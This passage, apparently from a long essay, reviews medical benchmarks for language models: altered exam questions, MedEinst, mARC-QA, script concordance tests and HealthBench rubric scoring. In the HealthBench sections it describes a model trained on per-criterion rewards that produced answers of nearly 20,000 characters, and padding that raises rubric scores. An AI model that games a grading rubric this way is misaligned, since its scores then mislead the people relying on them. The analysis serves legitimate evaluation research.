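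The gap between original and altered questions has therefore narrowed but not closed. In Guo's experiment GPT-4o lost 34.5 points, close to the 36.8 that Bedi found, and GPT-5.2 lost 25.5. GPT-5.2 had to answer immediately, without reasoning first, which may have lowered its score considerably. *Comparative Error Analysis of GPT-5.2 Reasoning Modes* cites an earlier comparison on radiology questions based on guidelines, in which GPT-5 scored 88.5% in its quick mode and 96.5% in its slower "Thinking" mode, although the difference on ordinary exam questions was smaller. Prompting a model to reason step by step is not a reliable substitute for training it to reason. When Guo's team prompted GPT-5.2 this way, its score on unaltered MedQA questions with three wrong options fell by 11.5 points.

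Guo's most worrying result is that the wording of the escape option changed how often GPT-5.2 chose it. One of the other question sets came from difficult real cases published in the *JAMA* family of medical journals. GPT-5.2 got 78.5% of these right when the correct answer was on the list. When it wasn't, the model chose "None of the above" about half the time. It chose "I don't know" only 25% of the time when that was offered instead, and "I need assistance" 20% of the time. The three options aren't quite equivalent, because a doctor who has ruled out every listed answer does know something. But when the list contained both "None of the above" and "I don't know", GPT-5.2 picked "I don't know" less than 1% of the time, even though it was often wrong.

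Recognising that none of the standard answers fits is a large part of handling an off-protocol case. An ordinary exam gives no credit for this, since a guess never scores worse than a blank. Guo and colleagues suspect that models guess when no answer fits because they are trained on human feedback, which rewards answers that seem helpful. They did not test this explanation, and training on many exam questions could plausibly have the same effect.

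### One changed fact about the patient

Removing an answer option doesn't change the patient described in the question. Real cases usually depart from protocol because of something about the patient, such as the blood-pressure drug that was causing the 87-year-old woman's swelling. A test closer to real practice would change one fact in the case and check whether the model changes its answer.

*MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does this on a large scale. It is named after the Einstellung effect, the psychological term for sticking with a familiar solution when the problem calls for a different one. The benchmark has 5,383 counterfactual pairs covering 49 diseases. Each pair contains two versions of a case that differ in a fact chosen to change the right answer. Researchers have applied the same idea to insurance claims.

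In one pair of cases, a 22-year-old man who smokes has sudden, stabbing chest pain, shortness of breath, a racing heart and low oxygen. Someone in his family has had a collapsed lung. In the control case, he has had one too, and the correct diagnosis is another collapsed lung. In the trap case, his own history is instead of a blood clot in a deep vein. Such clots can travel to the lungs, so the correct diagnosis becomes pulmonary embolism, a clot blocking an artery in the lung. Everything else is identical, including the misleading family history. The model in this example diagnosed a collapsed lung both times.

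The main score is the Bias Trap Rate. It counts only the pairs in which the model got the control case right, and asks how often the model then gave the same diagnosis for the trap case:

Bias Trap Rate = (pairs with the control case right and the old diagnosis repeated on the trap case) ÷ (all pairs with the control case right)

The rate was 51.9% for GPT-5, 60.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 43.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The table makes these rates easier to interpret by showing them next to the other possible outcomes, with the published percentages converted into counts per 1,000 pairs.

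| Per 1,000 pairs | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control case right | 543 | 536 | 421 |
| and trap case right | 158 | 110 | 124 |
| and old diagnosis repeated | 282 | 326 | 181 |
| and some other wrong diagnosis | 103 | 100 | 116 |

Chen and colleagues argue that stronger models are more prone to the trap because they have learned the common patterns more thoroughly. The table only weakly supports this. After getting the control case right, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both solved about 29% of the trap cases. Claude's lower Bias Trap Rate reflects the kind of mistakes it made. Gemini did worse, solving about 20% of the trap cases.

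The low scores on the control cases also need explaining, since a model that gets 96% on MedQA should not miss nearly half of the supposedly typical cases. One reason is that the researchers kept only cases in which the source dataset's probabilities for the correct diagnosis and its closest alternative were within half a percentage point of each other. Many of the control cases must therefore have been close calls, and a doctor might well have chosen the alternative. The text is also strange in places. The young man rates his pain 6 out of 10 and describes it as "heartbreaking" and "a knife stroke". An emergency doctor who suspected either diagnosis would order a scan, which the test doesn't allow.

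Four experienced physicians reviewed 1,500 of the pairs and approved 96% of them, so most of the answers are at least defensible. But approving a diagnosis is easier than making it, and the researchers report no scores for doctors diagnosing the cases themselves. When the benchmark was built, a panel of GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also had the easier task of judging whether each trap case pointed to its new diagnosis, and a pair was included only if at least two of them agreed. The same models then often failed to reach those diagnoses on their own. They seem to have the relevant medical knowledge but not to use it when a more familiar answer is available.

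Checking the evidence more systematically helped. The researchers built a system around a smaller model, Qwen3-32B. The system lists the facts of the case, looks up what distinguishes the candidate diagnoses, and identifies the evidence a doctor would expect with each one. The Bias Trap Rate fell from 43.5% to 33.8%, and accuracy on the control cases rose from 40% to 69%. Some of this gain probably came from the system's earlier practice on several hundred cases from the same dataset. The system still got both cases right in only 24% of pairs.

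MedEinst is closer to testing off-protocol cases than questions with the familiar answer removed are, since the model has to notice that the patient differs from the usual one. It still falls short, because any emergency textbook includes the rule that a doctor should consider a clot in a breathless patient who has had one before. The trap cases test whether a model picks the right rule when a more common one looks tempting, and provide little evidence of what it would do without a rule.

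In *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), Gu, Fu and colleagues at Microsoft tried both kinds of alteration on 175 questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the accompanying medical image. GPT-5 scored 66.3% with the images and 37.7% without them, when random guessing would give 20%. Shuffling the options lowered the score without images to 32.0%, so part of its success had depended on the order of the options. GPT-4o scored lowest without the images, at 3.4%, because it usually declined to answer, which was the sensible response.

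For another 40 questions, the researchers kept the text and swapped the picture for one that made a previously wrong option correct. Accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7% for GPT-5 and from 80.8% to 47.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the new pictures may have been harder to read, and again there are no doctors' scores to show how much harder. GPT-5 still got about half of the questions right, so it was using the new picture at least some of the time.

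### The altered questions that doctors also took

None of these experiments can show whether doctors' scores would have fallen less than the models' did. Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025) made that comparison earlier, in *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*. They wrote 100 multiple-choice questions, called mARC-QA, and gave them to doctors and models.

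The questions resemble licensing-exam questions, but each includes a detail that makes the usual answer wrong. In one, a patient who takes blood thinners and was born without a brain is drowsy. Drowsiness in a patient on blood thinners would normally suggest bleeding in the brain, and GPT-4o's answer still listed a bleed as possible. Another involves taking blood pressure from an amputated limb. The normal routine is to recheck a doubtful reading, and the answer from OpenAI's o1 was to do so on the forehead with a special cuff that does not exist. In a third, the patient appears unconscious, and the correct first step is to try to wake them.

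Other questions are closer to ordinary practice. Some give a test result at or just past the level at which a doctor would usually act, then add a fact that makes the usual cutoff irrelevant. An invented example is a marathon runner with a resting pulse of 45, which is below the normal range but needs no treatment if she feels well. About half of the questions offer gathering more information as an option, and sometimes it is the right answer. Three physicians voted on whether each question was reasonable for someone who had just finished medical school, so a lack of specialist knowledge shouldn't explain many of the errors.

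Five physicians averaged 66%. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 52%, followed by DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro at 50% and o1 at 48%. The physicians' lead over each model was statistically significant. The models were also overconfident. When the researchers asked each question 15 times, changing only the patient's age by a few days, the models often repeated the same wrong answer.

o1 scores 96.5% on MedQA. On similar-looking questions where the standard response is wrong, it scored 18 points lower than five doctors (a paediatrician, a neurologist and three internists), who worked online for up to two hours. We would expect this pattern if standard exams make AI look more competent than it is.

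But the comparison favours the doctors, because the researchers wrote the questions to exploit the weaknesses of LLMs. Somebody could just as easily write 100 questions to exploit the weaknesses of doctors, perhaps about rare drug interactions in patients who take a dozen medicines, and the ranking might well reverse. Kim and colleagues say that clinicians are unlikely to meet these cases, and that they wanted to find the ways models fail, not to predict competence on the ward. mARC-QA therefore gives some evidence that doctors do better than LLMs on off-protocol cases, but not a believable figure for the size of their lead.

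The doctors fell for the traps too, and on 20 of the 100 questions at least three of the five got the answer wrong. DeepSeek-R1 was reliably right on nine of those 20 and reliably wrong on eight. Judging by its explanations, on the nine it got right it had followed the details of the question, while most of the doctors had gone with their first impression. So doctors, like models, can think rigidly, and working together they might catch some of each other's mistakes.

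The comparison's age is a bigger problem, because the models date from around the end of 2024 and newer ones have improved on almost every medical test. Reasoning models lost less accuracy in Bedi's experiment, which suggests that they would also do better here. A rerun would need new questions, because Kim and colleagues published theirs and a model could have memorized the answers by now.

Later work suggests that the broader gap between exams and practice persists, but it doesn't show how doctors compare. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Ren, Fan and colleagues, 2026) found that exam gains from medical training did not carry over to its own set of authentic clinical cases, where even leading general-purpose models had significant gaps. Some of the mARC-QA researchers have since built a benchmark that can generate new questions on demand, which makes memorization much harder.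 *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Prem, Kuppa and colleagues, 2026) presented it in November, on the premise that models still do well on specialty-board questions but worse at complex medical reasoning. GPT-5.2 is the newest model with a score on any of the five altered-question tests, and more capable models have come out since. The five doctors who took mARC-QA remain the only human comparison on those tests.

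## Clinical reasoning tests where no guideline settles the answer

The altered exam questions all had an answer that a textbook would support. Many of a doctor's harder decisions are less definite, because she has to judge how much a new fact should change her mind. The 87-year-old woman's doctor had to decide how strongly swollen feet pointed to worsening heart failure in a patient who was also taking diltiazem, and no guideline gives a figure for that. Medical schools have tested this kind of judgment for decades with the script concordance test, and researchers have now given it to LLMs.

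### How a script concordance test works

A "script" is the network of knowledge a clinician builds up about an illness. *Script Concordance Tests* (Fournier, Demeester and Charlin, 2008) explains how to write questions that probe it. Each case opens with a short vignette about a patient for whom at least two diagnoses or treatments are reasonable. The question then names one of them as a hypothesis and adds a new fact, such as a test result. The candidate rates how the fact changes the hypothesis, from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely). A 0 means the fact makes no difference, not that the candidate doesn't know. Novices find 0 hard to use because it takes experience to say that a finding is irrelevant.

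In an invented example, a 60-year-old woman becomes breathless two days after a long flight. The hypothesis is a clot in her lung, and the new fact is that neither leg is swollen. A swollen leg would have suggested a clot that could travel to the lung, but many people with a clot in the lung have normal legs. The question is how much less likely the new fact makes the hypothesis.

The questions have no official answer, so a panel of experienced doctors takes the test first, each working alone. The credit for an answer is the number of panelists who chose it divided by the number who chose the most popular answer. If ten panelists split 6, 3 and 1 among three answers, those answers earn credits of 1, 1/2 and 1/6.

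| Rating | Panelists | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1 | 1 ÷ 6 ≈ 0.17 |
| −1 | 6 | 6 ÷ 6 = 1 |
| 0 | 3 | 3 ÷ 6 = 0.5 |
| +1 or +2 | 0 | 0 |

A candidate's score is her average credit per question, as a percentage. A multiple-choice exam writer would throw out a question that split the experts like this. Script concordance tests keep such questions because, Fournier and colleagues report, moderate disagreement makes a question better at separating experienced candidates from inexperienced ones.

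Under this rule, good doctors score well below 100%. A doctor who gave each answer with the same probability as the panel would average 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.17, or about 0.77, on this question. Real scores can be similar. In Lambert, Gagnon and colleagues (2009), *The script concordance test in radiation oncology*, 47 specialists averaged 76.7%, 38 residents 71.2% and 70 medical students 51.6%. An LLM that scores in the 60s may therefore be much closer to the specialists than people used to ordinary exam marks would think.

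### Ten models against students and doctors

*Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?* (McCoy et al., 2025) is the largest comparison. It uses 750 questions from ten datasets in several countries. Nine of the datasets had never been released, so the models are unlikely to have memorized most of the answers. The human scores came from 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 attending physicians (senior doctors who have finished their training).

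That first version tested four models, and the version published in the journal *NEJM AI* tested ten. According to PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, a summary of the published version, OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at 67.8%. GPT-4o scored 63.9%, o1-preview 58.2%, DeepSeek R1 55.5% and a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro 52.1%. The models matched or beat the students on several of the ten tests but fell short of senior residents and attending physicians.

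McCoy describes the models as already superhuman on multiple-choice exams, where the answer is usually settled, but they ranked somewhere between students and senior residents on questions with no settled answer. We would expect this gap if codified protocols inflate AI's scores. The comparison on unsettled questions also involves hundreds of doctors, whereas mARC-QA's relied on five.

The models also chose −2 and +2 too often and treated irrelevant facts as significant. In an interview for The Gateway's *Medical AI lacks clinical reasoning, U of A researcher finds*, McCoy said that about 30% of the questions contained such a red herring, and that the models treated it as significant about 90% of the time. These errors could lower a model's score by up to 27 points out of 100, less any partial credit from panelists who made the same mistake. Red herrings might therefore explain a large part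 of the gap between the models and the senior doctors.

McCoy said that the newer reasoning models were especially bad at this. Reasoning models had held up best on the altered exam questions, but here DeepSeek R1 and o1-preview both scored below GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model. PcMED Project suggests that learning to explain each step may make a model less flexible under uncertainty. But o3, which came first, is also a reasoning model, so the training can't be harmful in every case. A model that must write several paragraphs about a normal pair of legs may be more likely to treat them as significant, although nobody has shown that this is the cause.

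### What the panel's agreement is worth

The script concordance test doesn't use a guideline, but it still rewards conformity, now to the opinions of a panel of ten or twenty doctors. If the panel is wrong about the woman's legs, a candidate who answers correctly loses credit.

Some of the disagreement between the models and the panels could be the panels' error. For some findings, researchers have measured a likelihood ratio, which is how much more common the finding is in people with a disease than in people without it. This gives a correct answer that doesn't depend on anybody's opinion. *Accuracy of script concordance tests in fourth-year medical students* (Nseir, Elkalioubie and colleagues, 2017) cites a study that checked a panel of emergency consultants against likelihood ratios and raised doubts about using such a panel as the standard. The research on formulas and experts also gives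 reason for doubt, because panels have to decide how much weight to give one more fact, and formulas usually beat experts at a similar task.

The usual defence of the test is that scores rise with training, as they did in radiation oncology. This is decent evidence that the test measures something doctors learn on the job, but doctors also learn to think like those who trained them, which would raise scores too. A resident also shares habits with panelists from her own country, while a model has to answer ten tests from different places, possibly without information about whose habits apply.

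Nseir and colleagues also cite a study of 26 trainee doctors which concluded that candidates could exploit the rating scale by deliberately avoiding extreme answers. In the invented example, a 0 earns half credit, while a −2 earns only 0.17 even though it has the direction right. A model that overuses −2 and +2 will therefore lose points even when it understands whether a fact counts for or against a diagnosis. Some of the models' shortfall may come from this answering style, which a one-line instruction could fix.

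Researchers could test this by rescoring the same answers on a three-point scale (less likely, no change, more likely). If the models then caught up with the attending physicians, their problem was mainly the size of their ratings. I doubt they would catch up completely, because reacting to a red herring would still be wrong on that scale. The red herrings are therefore better evidence of poor judgment than the extreme ratings are.

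Nseir and colleagues also gave their own script concordance test to about 520 medical students in Lille, and it barely distinguished strong students from weak ones. In cardiology, 91% of the students who passed the ordinary exam also passed the script concordance test, as did 91% of those who failed the exam. But the test had only nine questions in each subject, and the students knew that it didn't count towards their grade, so the result is weaker evidence against this kind of test than it looks. The radiation oncology test had 70 questions and ranked people very consistently, so McCoy's 750 questions should be more than enough.

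A high score from a future model would need just as much caution. A model that always predicted the panel's most popular answer would score 100%, far above the 77% or so that specialists scored in radiation oncology. This would show that it can predict what a group of doctors will say, which is useful, but not that patients would do better under its care than under the doctors' care.

### Newer models on emergency cases

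The models in McCoy's study date from the first half of 2025 or earlier. The closest evidence on later models comes from *ER-Reason* (Mehandru, Garg and colleagues, 2025), a similar test whose updated version includes GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. An emergency physician turned 194 real patient records into cases with three to five competing diagnoses. The model receives new evidence in stages, and at each stage it rates how the evidence affects a diagnosis, then ranks all the diagnoses. Two emergency physicians rated the same evidence independently, and a third settled their disagreements.

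The two physicians gave exactly the same rating only 52.6% of the time, which shows how loose the standard is. Their final rankings of the diagnoses were more alike, with a correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean identical rankings. GPT-5.2's final rankings had a correlation of 0.63 with the physicians' consensus, the highest of the eight models. The two correlations aren't strictly comparable, since the first compares two individuals and the second compares a model with an agreed answer. But the newer models still seem to agree somewhat less with emergency physicians than the physicians do with each other.

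Longer reasoning again failed to help. GPT-5.2 did about equally well with and without its "Thinking" mode, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked the diagnoses significantly worse with extended thinking than without it. Claude also said that a fact mattered 737 times with extended thinking, compared with 418 times without it. GPT-5.2 said so only 354 times across the 787 questions, so it must often have answered that a fact changed nothing. Overreacting to new facts apparently depends on the model and its settings.

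Mehandru and colleagues argue that the models have enough medical knowledge but struggle to update their beliefs as evidence comes in. Their main evidence is that the models did much better when they were also given a physician's explanation of each piece of evidence. GPT-5.2 in Thinking mode put the right diagnosis first in 70.1% of cases without the explanations and 85.6% with them. But some of the explanations nearly reveal the answer. In one, the physician writes that a finding makes a pulmonary embolism the least likely diagnosis. The researchers accept that the explanations may help partly by pointing to what matters.

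Another of their results counts against the argument. When GPT-5.2 in Thinking mode received all the evidence at once and had to pick a diagnosis, it was right 61.9% of the time, compared with 70.1% when the evidence came in stages. Seven of the eight models did better in stages. If updating step by step were the main difficulty, removing the steps should have raised the scores.

### Where breast cancer specialists vote

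Some treatment decisions have no protocol because the evidence conflicts or doesn't exist. Every two years, specialists meet at the St. Gallen breast cancer conference to vote on such decisions. *Performance of large language models in ambiguous treatment scenarios* (Oseledchyk, Weber and Kasenda, 2026) tested four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, on 81 questions from the 2025 conference. Between 61 and 69 experts had voted on each question. The models picked the experts' most popular option 54% to 64% of the time, compared with about 30% for random guessing.

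The models' agreement with the experts was below 50% where the experts were divided and between 75% and 100% where they were nearly unanimous. Oseledchyk and colleagues conclude that the models mostly amplify the prevailing evidence and have trouble where evidence is lacking. These figures alone don't establish that, because an individual expert's agreement with the panel would also fall in divided cases. A panelist chosen at random agrees with the most popular option 40% of the time if 40% of the panel voted for it, and 95% of the time if 95% did. Evidence of a special weakness in ambiguous cases would require the models' agreement to fall faster than the panelists'.

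For the study, a breast cancer oncologist reviewed the models' reasons on the 40 questions where no more than two of the four models matched the panel. He judged the reasons inferior on 18 questions, defensible on 14 and insightful on 8. So on more than half of these questions, the models' disagreement with the experts wasn't clearly a mistake. This was one person's opinion, and he knew which answers were the panel's. But if he is roughly right, a score based on agreement with experts would substantially understate how well the models did.

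The 18 inferior answers seem to have missed relevant research. On seven questions about one class of drugs, none of the models mentioned a major trial called NATALEE, although one of them used its results correctly elsewhere. The models could have found the trial by searching the web, and a specialist would be unlikely to forget it. A model can fail this way in an off-protocol case without showing much about its judgment, because it answered without the relevant facts.

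### A failure rate above 80%

*Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro, on 29 cases that unfold in stages. The model first gives a differential diagnosis, a list of the conditions that could plausibly explain the symptoms. It then chooses tests, names the final diagnosis and recommends treatment. Failure rates on the differential diagnosis often exceeded 80%. A press release from the researchers' hospital system, Mass General Brigham, titled *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, says that every model failed more than 80% of the time at this stage but got the final diagnosis right in more than 90% of cases.

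Rao and colleagues interpret the gap as a sign that LLMs settle on a single answer too early, where a doctor would keep several possibilities open. Much of the gap probably comes from the scoring. The questions asked for all the answers that apply, and any response that wasn't fully correct counted as a failure. A model failed if it listed five of six plausible conditions, or if it listed all six and added a seventh.

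A rule like that makes long lists very hard to get right. If a question has ten options and a doctor judges each one correctly 85% of the time, independently of the others, she would fail the whole question about 80% of the time (1 − 0.85¹⁰). A final diagnosis is usually a single condition, so she would have far fewer chances to make a mistake.

The study's other figures fit this explanation. Every model averaged between 81% and 90% accuracy across all the stages, and the study's statistical model estimates that accuracy was about 21 percentage points lower on differential diagnosis than on final diagnosis. That gap is a real weakness, but it is much smaller than the failure rates of 80% and less than 10% suggest. The failure rate also can't show that the models settled too early, because it treats a list that is too long the same as one that is too short.

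The study's headline score, PrIME-LLM, should also be interpreted with care. It is the area of a pentagon whose corners mark a model's accuracy on five kinds of task. A model equally accurate on all five would score the square of that accuracy, so Grok 4's 0.78 corresponds to roughly 88% correct. The score ranks the models in almost the same order as plain accuracy does.

This test may also have had a protocol in effect, because the cases and the answer key both came from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work that anyone can read online. Medical students marked the models' answers against the manual's list of possibilities. If AI did well on whatever is written down, it should have done well here, particularly as the models may have seen the cases in training. The models often failed, which could mean that codification helps them less than one might think, or only that no one reproduces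 somebody else's list exactly.

Doctors' scores would help decide between these explanations, but Rao and colleagues did not design the study to compare models with people. They also left the models' optional reasoning settings off, which may have lowered the scores. According to epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026), a study in *Science* that did include physicians reached the opposite conclusion about diagnosis early in a case, where o1 outperformed them.

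## HealthBench and scoring by guideline-based rubrics

Rao and colleagues failed a model for a single missing diagnosis, whereas a rubric gives partial credit. It lists what a good answer should contain and how many points each item is worth, and a grader scores the items one at a time.

The best-known medical test of this kind is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025. It contains 5,000 simulated conversations about health with members of the public or clinicians, and the model being tested replies to the last message in each. HLTH (2025), a health-industry publication, reports that OpenAI built the test with 262 physicians from 60 countries, whose rubrics contain 48,562 different criteria. Another model, originally GPT-4.1, marks which criteria each reply meets.

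Because physicians wrote the criteria, HealthBench can cover off-protocol cases that a test generated from guidelines can't. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a conversation in which someone demands to know the cause of a headache but refuses to give any details. A reply earns points for expressing uncertainty and for recommending a professional. But each rubric works like a small protocol for its conversation, since a reply earns nothing for a good idea that isn't in the rubric.

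### How the points add up

Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for harmful or mistaken content. The score for a reply is:

Score = (points for all criteria met, positive and negative) ÷ (all positive points available)

The final score always lies between 0 and 1. Ravichandran and colleagues limit each reply's score to this range. NAVER's *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), which describes the Korean technology company's medical model, limits only the average, so a very harmful reply with a negative score still lowers the average.

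In an invented example, a woman writes that her father, who takes a blood thinner, has hit his head and now has a headache. He may be bleeding inside his skull and should go to an emergency department. One reply says only that. Another adds an explanation and a list of warning signs, but also suggests treating the headache with ibuprofen, which can make bleeding worse.

| Criterion | Points | Short reply | Long reply |
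|---|---|---|---|
| Says to go to the emergency department now | +7 | +7 | +7 |
| Explains why blood thinners make a head injury dangerous | +5 | 0 | +5 |
| Lists warning signs | +3 | 0 | +3 |
| Suggests ibuprofen | −6 | 0 | −6 |
| Total (15 available) | | 7 | 9 |
| Score | | 0.47 | 0.60 |

Most doctors would probably prefer the short reply, but the long one scores higher because its two extra items add eight points and the error subtracts only six.

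If an extra item earns *a* points but has a probability *r* of introducing an error that loses *b* points, including it raises the expected score whenever *a* is greater than *rb*. Harmless padding loses no points and occasionally matches a criterion. There is also no penalty for an error that the physicians did not foresee.

Some of the real rubrics are stricter than this and do prioritise the key decision. In another conversation from Ravichandran and colleagues, a clinician has a patient with haemophilia, a bleeding disorder, whose blood pressure is falling. A reply earns 10 points for telling the clinician in the first sentence or two to call for help, and loses 10 if it never does. The researchers' own product earned 7 points for advising fluids, but it left out the call for help and the exact dose of clotting factor. Its total was −3 points out of 25, so it scored 0.

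### Whether longer answers score better

*Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026), which presents a suite of 37 medical benchmarks, criticises HealthBench because its rubrics "reward exhaustive, risk-averse responses". The MedHELM researchers consider this a valuable test for a chatbot that works alone, but a poor match for the back-and-forth that clinicians expect from an assistant. When HealthBench came out, however, one of the researchers, Shah, told Fierce Healthcare in *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* that grading each answer against physicians' criteria was "a very good way to do such evaluations".

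Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, measured how answer length affected scores on their own rubric. They asked two models to interpret the same cases concisely, normally or in detail. Scores rose by about 5.8 points out of 100 for every extra 1,000 characters. The detailed answers presumably contained more useful content as well as more padding, so some of that rise was deserved.

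In more revealing experiments, NAVER researchers trained a model to do well on rubrics using two kinds of reward. The first counted each criterion separately, as HealthBench does. The second was a single overall mark from a judge who read the whole rubric, much like an OSCE examiner's global rating. The table shows the results on HealthBench Hard, a set of 1,000 especially difficult conversations.

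| | Criteria counted separately | One overall mark |
|---|---|---|
| Positive criteria met during training | 89.6% | 72.9% |
| HealthBench Hard score | 56.2 | 50.5 |
| Same score with a penalty for length | 3.8 | 31.9 |

Counting the criteria separately produced the higher score, but also answers about twice as long. The usual penalty is about 2.9 points for every 1,000 characters beyond the first 2,000. If NAVER used that rate, the fall from 56.2 to 3.8 implies answers of nearly 20,000 characters, or around 3,000 words, which few patients or doctors would read in full.

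Training on rubrics doesn't always have this effect. In *Health-SCORE* (2026), training on human-written rubrics shortened the model's answers from an average of 683 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 425. The length of NAVER's answers may therefore be due as much to its training method as to rubrics in general.

NAVER chose the overall mark at this stage for its finished model, whose results show that a rubric score can also rise without much change in other medical skills. Training raised the model's HealthBench Hard score from 23.8 to 51.5, well above Claude Opus 5 (42.3) and GPT-5.6 Sol (36.1). On multiple-choice questions about published *JAMA* cases, it scored 78.0% before training and 77.9% after, 11 points below Claude Opus 5.

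Some of the HealthBench gain is probably a real improvement. In a version of the model that answers without reasoning first, the largest gains were in context awareness, which includes asking for missing information, and in completeness. Accuracy rose less, and communication quality fell slightly. But the *JAMA* questions suggest that this fairly small model hadn't overtaken the best ones at medicine, although someone who saw only the HealthBench scores would conclude that it had.

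### How far physicians agree about the points

OpenAI also checked whether physicians agree on which criteria a reply meets. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites OpenAI's figures of 55% to 75% agreement between physicians. The grading model agreed with physicians about as often as they agreed with each other, so OpenAI could reasonably use it in their place, but neither the model nor the physicians grade precisely.

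Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 individual judgments from this check and found that the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. The physicians judged a criterion met about 77% of the time. Two physicians guessing at that rate would have disagreed about 35% of the time, so the actual agreement was better than chance, though not by a huge margin. Very little of the variation came from some physicians being stricter than others.

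Missing information or ambiguous wording in the conversation more than doubled the odds of disagreement among physicians, while genuine medical uncertainty had no effect. The second finding is mildly encouraging for off-protocol cases because it suggests that physicians can agree on whether a reply handled an open question well. But the criteria for those conversations may just be easy to check, such as whether the reply expressed uncertainty.

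A model used as a grader can have its own biases. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 healthcare studies that used model graders. Where the studies compared the grader with human experts, agreement was often moderate to strong but varied a lot between tasks. The known biases include a preference for longer answers, which would add to any advantage the rubric already gives them.

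### The claim that models beat doctors

In 2025 OpenAI said its latest models outperformed doctors on HealthBench, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. In 2026 it said that on a successor, HealthBench Professional, GPT-5.4 beat doctors who had unlimited time and web access, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. The newer test has 525 conversations that physicians wrote while trying out a chat assistant for clinicians, and in about a third of them the physician was trying to make the assistant fail.

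Those conditions are generous to the doctors and rule out the explanation that they were simply rushed, but brevity could still explain the result. A doctor answering a colleague's question would normally write a few sentences, and she has no reason to mention what the colleague already knows.

HealthBench Professional adjusts for length at the rate given above, but this helps a brief doctor very little. A doctor who writes 600 characters would gain only about 4 points, even if the adjustment credited her for all 1,400 characters below the 2,000 mark. In the head injury example, an answer loses 20 points just for omitting the warning signs. *MDIA* (2026), which describes a system tuned for this test, reports a similar pattern in the system's answers. Those under 2,000 characters averaged 0.47, because they omitted rubric items, while those between 4,000 and 5,000 averaged 0.71.

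So AI could score above doctors on the rubric partly because it is more thorough, just as students scored above experienced physicians on OSCE checklists. It is unclear how much of the gap this explains. Doctors might write very differently if they knew that completeness earned points, and a simple way to find out would be to compare their scores before and after telling them.

The most recent scores compare models only with one another. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reported length-adjusted HealthBench Professional scores of 63.4% for Astra, 60.9% for Claude Fable 5, 60.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 52.1% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI ran the Claude models itself. It later revised Astra's HealthBench results in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) because of a setup mistake, so the 63.4% figure may no longer hold.

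### Whether models follow guidelines

The worry about protocols assumes that models are good at following them. Models can at least recall what protocols say. Zhao and colleagues tested ten models on 319 multiple-choice questions about what a guideline recommends, and each model answered between 311 and 318 correctly.

Following a guideline in conversation is harder. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*, from March 2026, introduced the CPGBench test. The researchers extracted 32,155 recommendations from 3,418 guidelines and generated a conversation for each one in which a clinician would apply it. To measure detection, they asked models to identify the recommendation in the conversation and name the guideline it came from. To measure adherence, they removed the correct reply, had the model write its own, and used another model to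 check whether it followed the recommendation. These are the results for four of the eight models.

| Model | Identified the recommendation | Named the guideline | Followed the recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.5% | 29.7% | 63.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.6% | 13.2% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o | 82.7% | 7.9% | 41.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79.4% | 5.3% | 21.8% |

GPT-5 and the much smaller Llama 3 8B identified almost exactly the same share of recommendations, but GPT-5 followed nearly three times as many in its own replies. So GPT-5's advantage here doesn't come from knowing better what guidelines contain.

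GPT-5's 63% is also not far from the 55% to 60% agreement with guidelines that Kaul and Khurshid cite for doctors. The comparison is loose, because the figure for doctors comes from real care and CPGBench uses generated conversations. A model could also fail for a defensible reason, such as asking a question first or following another country's advice, since the guidelines come from nine countries and regions and two international bodies. Still, scores like these would be hard to explain if models followed guidelines almost perfectly, and models newer than GPT-5 would have to improve a lot to do so.

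### Charts judged against a fixed standard

The conversations in CPGBench contain the relevant facts, but in real work someone has to find them first. *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and Xue, 2026), a Scale AI project, tested 16 AI agents on 750 cases built from real hospital records. An agent searches a patient's chart and consults a fixed library of standards, including SEP-1, the Medicare sepsis bundle. It then answers a question about the patient's care with one of four verdicts: yes, no, not enough data, or medically ambiguous. The best agent was right 76.1% of the time and the worst 65.3%.

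One case concerns a patient with cirrhosis, or scarring of the liver, who had become confused. The agent had to say whether the chart showed what had triggered the confusion and whether anyone had checked for the expected triggers. The patient had stopped taking a medicine that prevents such episodes, a possible trigger, but also had fluid in the abdomen. The standard in such a case is to test that fluid for infection, the most dangerous possible trigger. The hospital's doctors had not done so, which made "not enough data" the right verdict. Thirteen of the 16 agents gave a definite answer anyway. The doctors had also departed from the standard, whether by oversight or for a reason the chart doesn't record.

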